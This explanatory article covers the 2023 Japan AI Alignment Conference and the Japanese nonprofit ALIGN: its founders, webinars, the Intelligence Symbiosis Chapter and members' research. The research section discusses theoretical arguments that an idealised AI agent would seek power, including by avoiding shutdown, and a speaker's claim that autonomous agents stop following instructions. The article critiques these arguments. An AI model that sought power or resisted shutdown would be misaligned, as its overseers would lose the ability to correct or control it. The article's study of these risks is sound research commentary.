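# The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) and the 2023 Japan AI Alignment Conference

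## Why was an AI alignment conference held in Tokyo in March 2023, and how did it go?

The Japan AI Alignment Conference was a workshop in Tokyo on 11 and 12 March 2023. Its hosts were Araya, a Tokyo firm that works on AI and neuroscience, and Conjecture, a London AI safety company. About fifty people met in a conference centre in the Kudanshita district, and others joined online. The hosts wanted Japanese AI researchers to take up AI alignment, which was already a research field in the United States and Britain but had hardly any following in Japan. Araya's chief executive, Ryota Kanai, also co-founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese nonprofit for alignment research, community building and outreach.

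AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value, and the research on that problem. Researchers disagree about whose intentions count. *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, by ALIGN's chair (Takahashi, 2024), gives two definitions. A British government report ties alignment to the values and intentions of a system's developer, while the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan wants systems that "robustly act in our collective interests". AI safety is the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, including misuse and accidents as well as misaligned systems. Some people who work on those wider harms distrust alignment research. *What is AI alignment?*, published in The Conversation in July 2023, criticises Silicon Valley's interest in alignment for neglecting bias, misuse and labour exploitation.

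*Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, Conjecture's review of its own event, reports that people in Japan already discussed AI safety but had paid very little attention to alignment. The organisers prepared a memo in English and Japanese explaining the difference for guests to read beforehand.

### The Japanese debate before 2023

Japan took up AI ethics early, after an embarrassing controversy over a journal cover. In 2014 the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) put a robot maid, drawn as a young woman holding a broom, on the cover of its journal. Wright (2023), in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, recounts that critics called the picture sexist and that Arisa Ema, a researcher in science and technology studies, persuaded the society to set up an ethics committee. The committee's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, later claimed in a JSAI notice (2017) that it had "a duty to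 lead a domestic discussion". Ema recalled in *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema* that the incident also led to a study group of engineers, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists.

The government followed in 2016, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications convened a panel of experts called the Conference toward AI Network Society. On 28 July 2017 the ministry published the panel's draft guidelines for AI research and development, which it announced in *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The nine principles included transparency, controllability, safety and accountability. None was binding, and the drafters wrote "NOT" in capitals when explaining that the text should not serve to introduce regulation. In March 2019 a Cabinet Office council merged this work into the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI,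 which cover areas including privacy, education and fair competition.

How much this achieved is open to dispute. Wright calls it "ethics-washing", meaning principles with little concrete detail and no means of enforcement. Ichikawa (2025) likewise finds that Japan's AI strategies stressed ethics and governance less than other countries' strategies did.

The ministry's panel had nonetheless discussed the central question of alignment, whether people can control future AI. One member told Wright that the panel had struggled to agree because the computer scientists thought future AI would be beyond human control, while the legal scholars insisted that people had to keep control of it. The panel settled for abstract wording and non-binding "soft law" that both camps could accept. Kanai's undated presentation to the same ministry, *AIスタートアップと社会* ("AI Startups and Society"), asked for training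 and career paths for people who would treat AI ethics as an engineering problem. One of his examples was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do.

Few people in Japan were working on AI alignment. Takahashi, who had advised on the 2017 guidelines, wrote that Japanese researchers still had "only a minor presence" in the field in 2024. As chair of ALIGN, Takahashi had reason to stress this gap, but Conjecture and the conference's funder also described it.

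### Hosts, planning and money

Araya was an unusual partner for an AI safety company. Kanai is a neuroscientist and a former reader at the University of Sussex, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's biography, *Ryota Kanai* (2023). Kanai's *レジリエントな非接触社会実現に向けて* ("Toward a Resilient Contactless Society") lists drone inspection of dangerous sites and automatic operation of construction machinery among Araya's businesses. The company also researches artificial consciousness as a route to general AI. Kanai gave the ministry two reasons for Araya's interest in ethics. The first was that work on conscious machines raises the question of what consideration they deserve. The second was that Araya can grow only if society adopts AI, which "inappropriate" talk of an AI threat might prevent.

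Conjecture, whose chief executive is Connor Leahy, joined the project after its staff had met Japanese researchers on earlier trips and found them curious about alignment. At best, the staff hoped the conference would start a conversation in Japan that would continue without them. In a middling outcome, they expected to meet two or three sharp researchers who wanted to work on the problem directly.

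Preparation took about three months, and the companies met for an hour each week. At Conjecture, one operations employee spent half their time on it and another spent a tenth, which together came to a little under two months of one person's work. Conjecture handled the Western invitations, including those to researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organisation in California. Araya handled the Japanese invitations, including those to RIKEN (a large national research institute), several universities, and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (a nonprofit that promotes brain-inspired general AI). The hosts sent the first invitations before they knew whether they could pay for anyone's travel.

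The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct donations and careers to where they do the most good, funded the conference with a grant of $72,827. Caleb Parikh, who evaluated the application, explained his decision in the fund's payout report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). He knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Asia, and the Japanese guests were mostly senior people who led laboratories or held research and technical posts. The grant would be successful if some of them turned to safety work or began to collaborate with Western alignment researchers. Parikh thought well of the Western guest list but said he could not judge the Japanese one with much confidence.

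Parikh's reservations were about Conjecture. He pointed to a published critique of the company, without endorsing all of it, and wrote of "the questionable integrity and judgement of their CEO". He was unsure whether the conference would increase Conjecture's influence in ways he would regret. He also doubted how much the grant would change, because a company with flexible funds can seek a grant for its most attractive project and then spend the money this frees up on something weaker. Because of these worries, he rated the grant about a quarter as cost-effective as it might otherwise have been, though he did not consider the figure very reliable. He still recommended the grant and called the case for it in advance "pretty solid", which indicates how much he valued access to a research community that hardly anyone else was trying to engage.

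### The two days

The programme had four half-day blocks. The first, on Saturday morning, was meant to establish common ground. The *JAC2023 Agenda* lists an opening by Leahy, then a conversation between Kanai and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, about how the West and Japan approach the subject. The morning continued with a half-hour introduction to alignment, an overview of Japanese safety research and discussion in groups of five.

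On Saturday afternoon the participants split into groups by theme. One group discussed interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and another discussed the conceptual and philosophical side of alignment. The remaining groups compared current alignment techniques with the abilities of current systems, or discussed policy and how to strengthen the field in Japan.

Sunday morning was set aside for short talks by participants in one room and open conversation in the other. *Event details*, Conjecture and Araya's conference website, lists Hiroshi Yamakawa of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative on "digital sapience", Kanai on consciousness and intelligence, and the philosopher Robert Long on AI sentience. It also lists Richard Ngo on the arguments for expecting misaligned AI, Siméon Campos on the governance of general AI, and two talks by Jan Kulveit, one of them on how technical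 and social alignment problems interact. Three of the eight talks concerned machine minds, a large share for an alignment meeting. In the afternoon, groups were to draft research proposals and discuss careers, funding and the future of AI safety in Japan, before a final session for everyone and closing remarks from Kanai.

Conjecture later wrote that the agenda had gone as hoped, so the programme is a fair guide to what happened. It is unclear who gave the introduction to alignment, because the website lists Adam Shimi, the agenda document lists Beren Millidge, and Conjecture did not name the speaker when it reviewed the talk. It is also unclear whether Leahy held a 45-minute question session with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and one of the best-known pessimists about AI. The agenda document includes the session, but the website's timetable lists the thematic groups in that slot.

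### Attendance, survey and aftermath

The hosts had planned for 30 to 40 people, but 65 took part, with 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. The hosts turned several more away for lack of room. The grant works out at about $1,500 for each of the 48 people who came in person.

In a survey after the event, 91% of respondents said they would recommend the conference to a friend. They rated networking as its most valuable part, and most gave every other part four out of five. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before. When asked how the conference had affected their thinking, most respondents expressed urgency and concern and said they wanted to direct their research towards alignment. Western participants were less enthusiastic, and one did not find the event helpful at all.

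These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Conjecture didn't say how many people responded, so 91% could mean 10 people out of 11 or 59 out of 65. The hosts wrote and ran the survey, and their guests answered it soon after two days of hospitality and good conversation. People who enjoyed the conference may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also judged their own learning, with no test before or after, and people can easily say they intend to change their research without doing so. The lukewarm answers from Western guests are perhaps the most believable, since politeness would have led them to answer more favorably.

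What participants did afterwards is better evidence of how the conference went. Anneke Pogarell and Moon Nagai, organisers connected with the Centre for Effective Altruism, worked with other participants to set up a Slack channel on alignment in Japan. It soon had nearly 150 members, more than twice the conference's attendance. Some participants began translating alignment texts into Japanese, and others planned to apply for grants. Conjecture was in talks with two researchers about projects, and Araya hired a researcher to work on alignment full-time. The hire is stronger evidence than the Slack membership because paying a salary is a bigger commitment than joining a channel. Together, the hire and the talks roughly match Conjecture's middling expectation.

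WIRED Japan covered the conference and interviewed Kanai, probably in a story from the second week of April whose headline said that the practice of AI alignment "from Japan" had begun. The magazine's podcast discussed that story in an episode whose title shows how awkward the subject was to present, *人類が滅びる前にAIアラインメントという“ブレーキ”を* (2023), roughly "Before humanity perishes, the 'brake' of AI alignment".

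### What went wrong

WIRED's editors had spelled out the English word "alignment" phonetically and then compared it to a brake. The metaphor fits poorly, since a brake stops a machine and alignment is supposed to make it go where people want. Participants in Tokyo spent a good deal of time on how to convey the term. They said it translates badly into Japanese, which makes a "misaligned" system harder to picture and might slow the growth of a community under that name.

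The introductory talk made matters worse: Conjecture conceded that it was too quick and too technical, and participants said they had wanted more of the field's history. All the guests spoke English, but some more easily than others, and the organisers wished they had slowed the speakers down, translated slides and invited more bilingual people who knew the Western arguments.

A scheduling error also reduced Japanese attendance, because RIKEN held an institute-wide event on the same weekend. Araya had checked public listings before setting the date and learned of the clash only some weeks later, after the invitations had gone out. Some RIKEN researchers came anyway, but others who had wanted to come declined. Checking with key guests before choosing the date would probably have prevented the clash.

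The conference did little for participants who already knew the field. Most of the programme explained alignment to newcomers, there were no separate groups for advanced participants, and Conjecture thought the experienced people's research ideas had probably not advanced at all. This was a serious drawback for an event that took two days, plus international travel, from some of the field's specialists, and the grant figure doesn't account for their time. The closing sessions also didn't produce the concrete research directions promised in the agenda, and some participants left without a research plan or any idea where to look for funding. Conjecture also admitted that it had not checked the competence of the people it invited, and that some "didn't appear very skilled".

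### The religious explanation

Conjecture thought that cultural assumptions were a deeper obstacle than vocabulary. Its organisers described Japan as more optimistic about technology than the West. They wrote that assumptions with roots in Buddhism and Shinto lead Japanese thinkers to conclude that a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would be conscious and aligned by default. They based this on their impressions and on one remark by a senior RIKEN researcher, who said at the conference that it was "obviously impossible" to control a superintelligence, "but living alongside one seems possible".

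The remark is weak support because someone can believe coexistence is possible without believing it will happen by default, and many Western pessimists would agree that control is impossible. The computer scientists on the ministry's panel had made the same point about control years earlier, and in Wright's account their argument did not involve religion.

Several published sources support the broader idea. In MIT Media Lab's *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, the lab's former director Joi Ito quotes the cartoonist Osamu Tezuka, creator of Astro Boy, who linked Buddhism to a "simply quiet acceptance" of robots in Japan. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a Japanese cultural assumption that designers will build robots to uphold society's values, so ethical scrutiny stays shallow. JSAI's 2017 guidelines end with the statement that AI itself should follow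 them to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". Survey data partly support the idea. Among 3,781 respondents in Japan and the United States, the Japanese showed more moral care for robots.

All of this is about robots, though, and mostly about whether people accept or care about them. Someone can feel tenderly towards a robot dog and still expect a superintelligence to be dangerous. Scholars also dispute the religious explanation of these attitudes. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, describes how some anthropologists trace Japan's supposed harmony with machines to an "animist unconscious", and Wright counts Gygi among the critics of that account. Wright also interviewed people who drafted Japan's AI principles, and they gave different explanations of the phrase "AI network society". One saw in it a distinctively Japanese way of thinking, with no sharp line between subject and object.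 Another said that the ministry had coined it to win a turf war with two rival ministries.

Japanese researchers also write about public anxiety over AI. *What Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) Be?*, an essay by University of Tokyo researcher Hori (2016), warns that one cannot simply tell anxious people not to worry. Kanai's concern that talk of AI as a threat might spread would make little sense if Japan took friendly machines for granted. Conjecture's own survey also fits poorly with its theory, since most respondents came away worried after only two days.

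Part of what Conjecture saw has a simpler explanation. Araya, a company that is trying to build conscious AI, chose the Japanese participants, so machine consciousness was, not surprisingly, a prominent topic. Attitudes to robots probably do differ between Japan and the West, but the link from those attitudes to a belief in a benign superintelligence is Conjecture's own inference. A rushed talk and an untranslatable word could explain much of the trouble without it.

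### World A and World B

Conjecture ended its review undecided between two scenarios. In "World A", a few bright students and companies in Japan now talk about alignment, but the talk may not spread or contribute ideas to the field. In "World B", the same small cohort grows and produces valuable research or arguments. The organisers thought everything they had seen was consistent with both scenarios. They had already paid nearly all the costs, so only the benefits remained uncertain.

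In World A, further events would probably not be worthwhile for Conjecture, although another host who avoided its mistakes might do better. In World B, more conferences would be useful, though Conjecture might not be the right organiser. The first hint of which world was the real one came within months, in the fund's report by Bergal and colleagues. Parikh had not yet reviewed the results of the grant, but he added an update saying Conjecture had told him that some of the Japanese participants were thinking of founding an alignment organisation.

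## Who founded the AI Alignment Network, and what does it do?

Koichi Takahashi, Ryota Kanai and a few other researchers set up the AI Alignment Network in 2023. It is probably the organisation that some of the Japanese guests had in mind. It is a volunteer body whose leading members all have jobs elsewhere. They write research papers, run online talks and study groups, and since January 2026 have had a separate chapter working on coexistence between people and AI.

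### Founding date and legal form

Takahashi, who chairs ALIGN, has given two founding dates. Takahashi dated the founding to 2023 in an abstract for a public event in Yokohama, published on the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology's event page, *WCCI 2024 Open Forum on AI Governance* (2024). In slides shown at the event on 30 June 2024, Takahashi dated it to September 2024, which was still more than two months away.

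Takahashi most likely meant September 2023. Takahashi may instead have been thinking of the public launch, because ALIGN had planned its main event of the year for 9 September 2024. Shoka Kadoi, who took part in ALIGN's discussions, wrote on the forum LessWrong about a symposium celebrating its establishment, presumably the same event. But ALIGN was clearly running by June 2024, when Takahashi reported webinars and about 100 active volunteers. It is fairly certain that ALIGN was founded in 2023, though the month is a guess.

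ALIGN is legally a general incorporated association (一般社団法人). Two or more people can form one by registering it, and it can hold money and sign contracts in its own name but may not distribute profits to its members. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications described ALIGN this way in March 2025, when it listed Takahashi as ALIGN's representative director among the members of its Conference toward AI Network Society.

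### Links to the 2023 conference

ALIGN's strongest link to the 2023 conference is Kanai, whose company, Araya, co-hosted it with Conjecture. Ippei Fujisawa, one of ALIGN's directors, works at Araya, and another director, Hiroshi Yamakawa, was a listed speaker. The hosts also expected guests from RIKEN, where Takahashi leads a research group, but it is unclear whether Takahashi attended.

The claim that the conference led to ALIGN is a reasonable inference. The timing fits, and so does Conjecture's remark to its funder, although the funder's report did not name the planned organisation. But the founders did not need Conjecture to introduce them, since Takahashi belonged to the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which Yamakawa chairs. Takahashi had also written about the future of machine intelligence in 2018. The conference may have given people who already knew each other an occasion to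 organise and some useful contacts abroad.

### The people

Takahashi works on automating science. At RIKEN he helped develop a robot that searched, without human direction, for the best conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. He is also a project professor at Keio University and an expert member of the JSAI's special interest group on general AI. Kanai runs Araya and, according to SCAI, also manages a project on brain-machine interfaces in the Japanese government's Moonshot research programme.

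The directors in 2024 were Fujisawa, Yamakawa and Yusuke Hayashi. Fujisawa's expertise is in physics and AI, and Yamakawa is a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo. *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile from the Tokyo art and technology centre CCBT, describes Hayashi's graduate work on quantum entanglement around black holes and then a job at the Bank of Japan. There Hayashi was troubled that economists had no sound framework for how citizens and companies make rational decisions.

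Ryuichi Maruyama was ALIGN's "tentative" chief operating officer. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, was its external adviser.

Hayashi's slides for a talk in June 2025, *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("New Horizons for AI Alignment"), list the same chair, co-founder and directors as a year earlier, with Maruyama's title still provisional. The only addition is David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research agency, apparently as a second adviser.

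Esa Koskinen (2026) counted six board members in *Case for Funding AI Safety in Japan*, but there is no list of names for that year. Koskinen is a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, a study group in the same city. Takahashi, Kanai, the three directors and Maruyama would add up to six, but Koskinen may have counted differently. The Japanese original of Kadoi's post gives the title of director only to Yamakawa and Hayashi. The English version, which Kadoi produced with machine translation, also calls Yoshinori Okamoto, who works with them, a board member.

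### Research

Takahashi wants ALIGN to study more than the behaviour of individual AI models. His slides divide the field by whether the AI exists today or lies in the future, and by whether the problem concerns a single model or a whole society. Beyond the usual work on today's models, he includes the control of more capable and autonomous systems, and the question of how a society of people and many AI systems could stay harmonious, both now and after general AI arrives.

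This is a very wide remit for a handful of people, covering social science, the design of institutions and artificial consciousness as well as the usual technical topics. It suits the founders, who could treat most of their existing interests as part of alignment. In 2024 the members' projects ranged from the mathematics of how language models learn to the stability of a society that includes a superintelligence.

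Hayashi has argued that Japanese researchers have good reason to work on alignment even though, in his view, Japan is not in the race to build general AI. Most of the world's researchers are shut out of that race too, so he expects them to move into newer areas such as safety. He also thinks outsiders can contribute without knowing how the most advanced systems work inside. As an example, he cites OpenAI, which invited outside researchers to test its o3 model before release and drew its list of possible dangers from the work of outside bodies, including METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

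The example shows that outsiders can matter, but it is less encouraging for ALIGN than Hayashi suggests. Those three bodies have paid specialists, and they built their reputations largely by testing advanced models. ALIGN is better placed to do theoretical work, which requires little beyond its members' time.

### Talks, study groups and other plans

ALIGN's most regular public activity has been its webinars. They normally run for an hour on Zoom, with a five-minute introduction, a 45-minute talk and ten minutes of questions. Speakers and slides are in English, but the audience may ask questions in Japanese. This makes taking part a little easier for people who follow English better than they speak it, a difficulty the organisers of the 2023 conference had also noticed.

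Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, gave the second talk, on whose values AI should follow when people disagree. AI Alignment Network's *#2 Tan Zhi Xuan on the pluralism in AI Alignment* records an attendance of 22. ALIGN invited Allison Duettmann, head of the Foresight Institute, to give the thirteenth talk on 25 January 2025. Her topic was differential technology development, the idea that society should speed up technologies that make it safer while limiting the risks from the rest. AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #13 with Allison Duettmann* records an attendance of 35.

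In the next, much more abstract talk, Vanessa Kosoy presented infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical framework for describing the world without starting from a particular agent's viewpoint. Kosoy hopes to use it to build systems that learn what people value without picking up perverse incentives. The talk drew 61 people, according to AI Alignment Network's *ALIGN Webinar #14 with Vanessa Kosoy*.

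These are the event platform's figures and may include people who registered but did not attend. Three talks out of at least fourteen are too few to show that the audience was growing. Still, ALIGN could apparently attract several dozen people to a difficult lecture in English, which is respectable for a subject with so few researchers in Japan. By 2026, Koskinen described ALIGN's main activity as monthly panel talks, along with efforts to raise researchers' awareness of the subject.

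Between talks, much of the community's activity takes place on Slack. Kadoi described researchers from various fields holding discussions there, mostly in Japanese, on topics that included threats to human survival. Takahashi counted about 100 active members in June 2024, and a year later Hayashi reported more than 290 community members. The community probably grew, but not necessarily threefold, because the second figure may include many people who joined the workspace but never post. It is unclear whether this workspace was connected to the alignment channel that participants set up after the 2023 conference.

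ALIGN has run study groups on AI governance, mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a model performs internally) and "guaranteed safe AI", an approach that seeks mathematical proof that a system will stay within set limits. Tokyo's other study group, AI Safety Tokyo, began in January 2023. It lists ALIGN among the groups it works with, and it invited Hayashi to present a paper he had written with Takahashi.

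In slides from June 2024, Takahashi set ALIGN the target of making alignment and safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration" in Japan within 18 months. ALIGN planned to start an introductory course on alignment on 10 July 2024, which Takahashi called the first in Japanese. It was also holding a "Superintelligence Future Scenario Contest" with the JSAI. The September symposium went ahead, but it is unclear whether the course opened or who won the contest. The course would have been especially useful because almost everything else ALIGN offered was for people already interested in alignment, and often required them to follow a technical talk in English.

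### The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

ALIGN's largest new project since then grew out of a personal campaign by Yamakawa. On 13 June 2025 he published the Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto, which calls for humans and AIs to live together and protect each other's well-being, and began to collect signatures. Some people hesitated to sign. In *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue*, Yamakawa explains that he started a series of public discussions to find out why and to win them over. Three took place in July and August 2025, and a fourth on 23 December.

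The opening discussion took place in an office tower in Tokyo's Roppongi district, with more people attending online. Hitoshi Matsubara, a veteran researcher known for his work on AI that plays shogi (Japanese chess), said he had agreed to sign "almost reflexively" and attributed this to growing up with Astro Boy. He then joined Yamakawa and bioshok, a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, to discuss why support was slow to spread. AI Alignment Network's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* gives several explanations, including that some people expect AI to overtake humanity so quickly that symbiosis seems unrealistic. Others work for AI companies and find it hard to sign publicly because their employers officially describe AI as a tool.

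A week later the subject was an "AI immune system", in which some AI systems would watch for others that go wrong and restrain them. The guest was Kazuya Saginawa, an entrepreneur who builds decentralised technology for personal data, according to the AI Alignment Network's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (2025).

On 1 January 2026, ALIGN launched the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which gave the campaign a permanent home, with Yamakawa as chair. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) invited researchers, volunteers and donors to join, though the chapter had not yet settled its mission. In March, the chapter published a logo and relaunched its website.

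The chapter's council, which includes Yamakawa, has 14 members, more than twice as many as Koskinen counted on ALIGN's own board. It also covers more disciplines. Eight members list a university affiliation, and their fields include legal philosophy, phenomenology and computational neuroscience. One is the Kyoto University roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi, whose theory of how groups come to share beliefs has influenced Hayashi. Hayashi and bioshok are also members, along with a sociologist of risk, a consultant and the head of the data science company Bitgrit.

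This breadth suits a chapter concerned with how whole societies might live with AI. ALIGN's founders are mostly physicists, neuroscientists and AI researchers, so they could not easily supply it themselves. However, council membership is weak evidence of how much work a member will do.

### Money and volunteers

Donors give to the chapter through ALIGN by filling in its application form and marking the gift for the chapter's purposes, according to AI Alignment Network's *Donate to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter*. The page lists two founding supporters, Yamakawa and Bitgrit. The chapter's two known backers both have a place on its council, which suggests that the chapter had not yet raised much money from outsiders.

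Koskinen put ALIGN's whole budget at roughly zero. Koskinen disclosed an interest in the matter, since AI Safety Tokyo was in the same position and the estimate was meant to persuade donors to give Japanese groups about $2.1 million. The figure is still believable, because an organisation with a steady income would probably not have left its chief operating officer provisional for a year, and ALIGN's regular activities are all cheap. A webinar takes a Zoom account, a speaker willing to give up an hour and someone to write the invitation. ALIGN's leaders can work for it unpaid because they draw salaries from employers such as RIKEN, Keio University and Araya.

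Larger projects are much harder for a group like this. The 2023 conference depended on a grant and paid organisers, so ALIGN could not repeat it without a sponsor. Teaching also needs regular staff. TARA Tokyo, which teaches an existing technical curriculum, has three part-time teaching assistants and funding for about half a full-time post. ALIGN would have had to write or translate its course first. It also cannot offer a salary to a young researcher who wants to work on alignment full-time, whereas Araya did so after the conference.

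Even raising money takes time that volunteers rarely have. Koskinen estimates that winning a grant from a Western funder takes 50 to 200 hours. A volunteer with five free hours a week would need ten to forty weeks, with no time left for other ALIGN work.

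## What research have ALIGN and its members published?

ALIGN's members have mostly published theory and proposals, with hardly any experiments. Their most technical paper is about why an ideally intelligent agent might seek power. Yamakawa has written the most, a series of proposals for living alongside AI that people cannot control.

### Takahashi's map of the field

In 2024, Takahashi called work on aligning a single model "micro" alignment and work on aligning a whole society "macro" alignment. Micro alignment includes training on human feedback, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and interpretability. Macro alignment includes governance, the social sciences and the study of systems with many agents. Takahashi argued for widening the field because AI keeps changing and does not work in isolation.

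The distinction matters because a society of aligned models could still produce bad outcomes. Suppose every shop in a city uses an AI agent that sets prices exactly as its owner wishes. The agents could still learn to keep prices high together, and testing any one of them might not reveal it. In the narrow sense, alignment is a relation between one model and its developer or users. Takahashi also wants social harmony, which is a much vaguer goal. Researchers can check whether a model follows instructions, but they have no agreed measure of harmony.

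Takahashi had thought about such societies before ALIGN existed. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, translated a paper he had presented in Japanese in 2018. It describes four long-term outcomes:

- **Singleton:** One superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, which Takahashi defines as an effective answer to every move its opponents could make.
- **Multipolar:** A singleton remains technically possible, but treaties, politics or rivalry prevent one.
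- **Ecosystem:** Technical limits stop any AI from getting that far, and many AIs come to depend on one another. People rely on them too heavily to switch them off, as they do with the internet.
- **Upper bound:** Machines never learn to operate without human instructions.

Which outcome follows depends on six constraints, which concern an AI's autonomy, its ability to redesign itself, the energy that computation needs, the time it takes to develop new hardware, competition with other agents, and distance. On energy, Takahashi calculates that an affordable device could physically match the brain's computing power, but that going far beyond it on conventional chips would take a great deal of energy.

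Takahashi argues that predicting what rivals will do becomes so much harder as the problem grows that extra computing power generally brings only logarithmic gains. An agent slightly ahead of the others therefore cannot count on beating them. A lucky lead could still become permanent if the leader exploits it before its rivals catch up. Takahashi gives no probabilities. The paper also starts by assuming that inventions spread after a time and that temporary imbalances even out, and both assumptions favour a balance of power.

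### Why an ideal agent might seek power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that an ideally intelligent agent would seek control over its future partly out of something like curiosity, and not only to secure its rewards.

They start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI considers every computable world that could have produced its observations and gives simpler worlds more weight. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

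Σ w(ν | h) · Q*(ν, h, a)

Here *h* is the history so far and *w* is the weight on a possible world *ν*. *Q\** is the future reward the agent can expect in that world if it takes action *a* and then acts perfectly. If *Q\** for an action is 10 in a world with weight 0.7 and 0 in the only other possible world, the action scores 7. No real computer could run AIXI, because the sum covers infinitely many worlds and the agent must search every possible sequence of actions.

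Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It avoids that search by predicting its own behaviour. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies, or rules for choosing actions, and gives more weight to those that predict its actions correctly. It judges each action by what would follow if it then behaved as the mixture predicts. Catt and colleagues proved that under suitable conditions its performance eventually matches AIXI's.

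Empowerment is the most information an agent's actions can carry about its future states:

Empowerment = max over p of I(z; h′ | h) = max over p of E[log₂ (p(z | h′) / p(z | h))]

In this formula, *z* is a sequence of actions, *h′* is the history after them, and *p* gives the probability that the agent chooses each sequence. The fraction compares how well an observer could guess the actions after seeing the outcome with how well they could before. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits.

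Suppose an agent chooses among four actions with equal probability. If each action reliably leads to a different state, the outcome reveals the action with certainty, and the agent has log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four lead to the same state, the outcome reveals nothing about the action, and the agent has log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 bits. It also has 0 bits if every action leads to one of four states at random, because it can't control which state it reaches.

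Exact empowerment is hard to compute in a large world, so researchers use an approximation called variational empowerment. In simplified form, Hayashi and Takahashi's main equation is

Variational empowerment = empowerment − E[Σ D(π* ‖ ζ)]

The last term measures how far Self-AIXI's mixture of policies, *ζ*, is from the best policy, *π\**. It is never negative, and it shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Variational empowerment then reaches its maximum, and Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI approaches in the limit, maximises empowerment. They also connect this result to active inference, a theory in which agents act to reduce surprise. The theory's central quantity, free energy, includes a term equal to negative variational empowerment.

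In earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, an agent seeks power, such as by gathering resources or avoiding shutdown, because this helps it earn rewards. Hayashi and Takahashi add a motive that does not depend on reward. They imagine two regions that offer the same short-term reward, one with many possible actions and the other with few. An agent that values empowerment prefers the first. They warn that even an AI scientist that wanted only to find the truth might therefore seek power. The example bears on Takahashi's own work on automating science.

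The equation does not establish this preference, however. For example, a junction might offer 2 bits of empowerment and a dead end none, with imperfect learning lowering the agent's variational empowerment by half a bit in each. As the agent learns, its variational empowerment rises from 1.5 to 2 bits at the junction and from −0.5 to 0 at the dead end, but nothing in the equation makes it leave the dead end for the junction. To explain the preference, Hayashi and Takahashi observe that earning reward often requires more control, which is Turner's explanation again. Their two-region example has the same weakness. AIXI maximizes long-term reward, so it would already prefer the open region whenever the extra options were likely to increase that reward.

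The appendix is also inconsistent about the action rule, which contains a weighted term meant to nudge the agent towards the best policy. The weight is positive in one place and negative in another, but only a negative weight would push the agent the right way.

Hayashi and Takahashi assume that the true world is among those the agent considers, that the agent has unlimited computing power and memory, and that it can approximate its own empowerment. They acknowledge that these assumptions are idealised, and they report no experiments. The paper doesn't show that any trained model seeks power, since a real model has limited computing power and may have learned quite different habits. It does suggest a feasible experiment in which small trained agents are given equal rewards in open and closed regions to see which regions they prefer.

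Hayashi went further in his June 2025 talk. He argued that developers can reach general AI only by making agents more autonomous, but that more autonomous agents tend to stop following instructions. The paper does not support this conclusion, because a system could do most human work without approaching AIXI, and having many options is different from disobeying.

### Two projects from 2024

In his 2024 slides, Takahashi also presented a project on when transformers, the neural networks behind language models, learn structure in their training data. The project used singular learning theory, which draws on the mathematician Sumio Watanabe's work. Many settings of a neural network's parameters can fit the data equally well, unlike in simple statistical models, where one setting fits best. The theory uses the geometry of those settings to measure the model's effective complexity.

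Its main quantity, the learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of good parameter settings grows as the allowed error increases. With one parameter *w* and an error of *w*², the range of values with error below ε grows as ε to the power ½, so the coefficient is ½. With an error of *w*⁴, the coefficient is ¼, because the error rises more slowly near the best value and the model is effectively simpler. The project would track the coefficient at each training step, presumably to look for changes that show when the model learns a new structure.

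Takahashi listed a paper by Hayashi and others as under review, but it does not seem to have been published. When Hayashi reviewed the theory a year later, the transformer results he cited were from George Wang and colleagues, who had used a local version of the coefficient. Another group may have obtained the results first.

The other project was about whether a society of humans, AIs and superintelligences could be stable, and under what conditions. It used collective predictive coding, Taniguchi's theory of shared beliefs. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) explains the theory through a naming game. Two agents observe the same object, each with only partial information. One proposes a name based on what it has seen, and the other accepts or rejects it according to its own beliefs. After many rounds, without access to each other's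 minds, they settle on names that approximate what a single observer would conclude from both sets of observations.

Taniguchi and colleagues, including Hayashi, apply the game to science. A researcher's paper takes the place of the proposed name, and peer reviewers accept or reject it based on what they know. According to Hayashi's slides, a Royal Society journal published their paper. Takahashi also listed an analysis of stability with superintelligences as in preparation by Hayashi and Yamakawa, but it doesn't appear to have come out.

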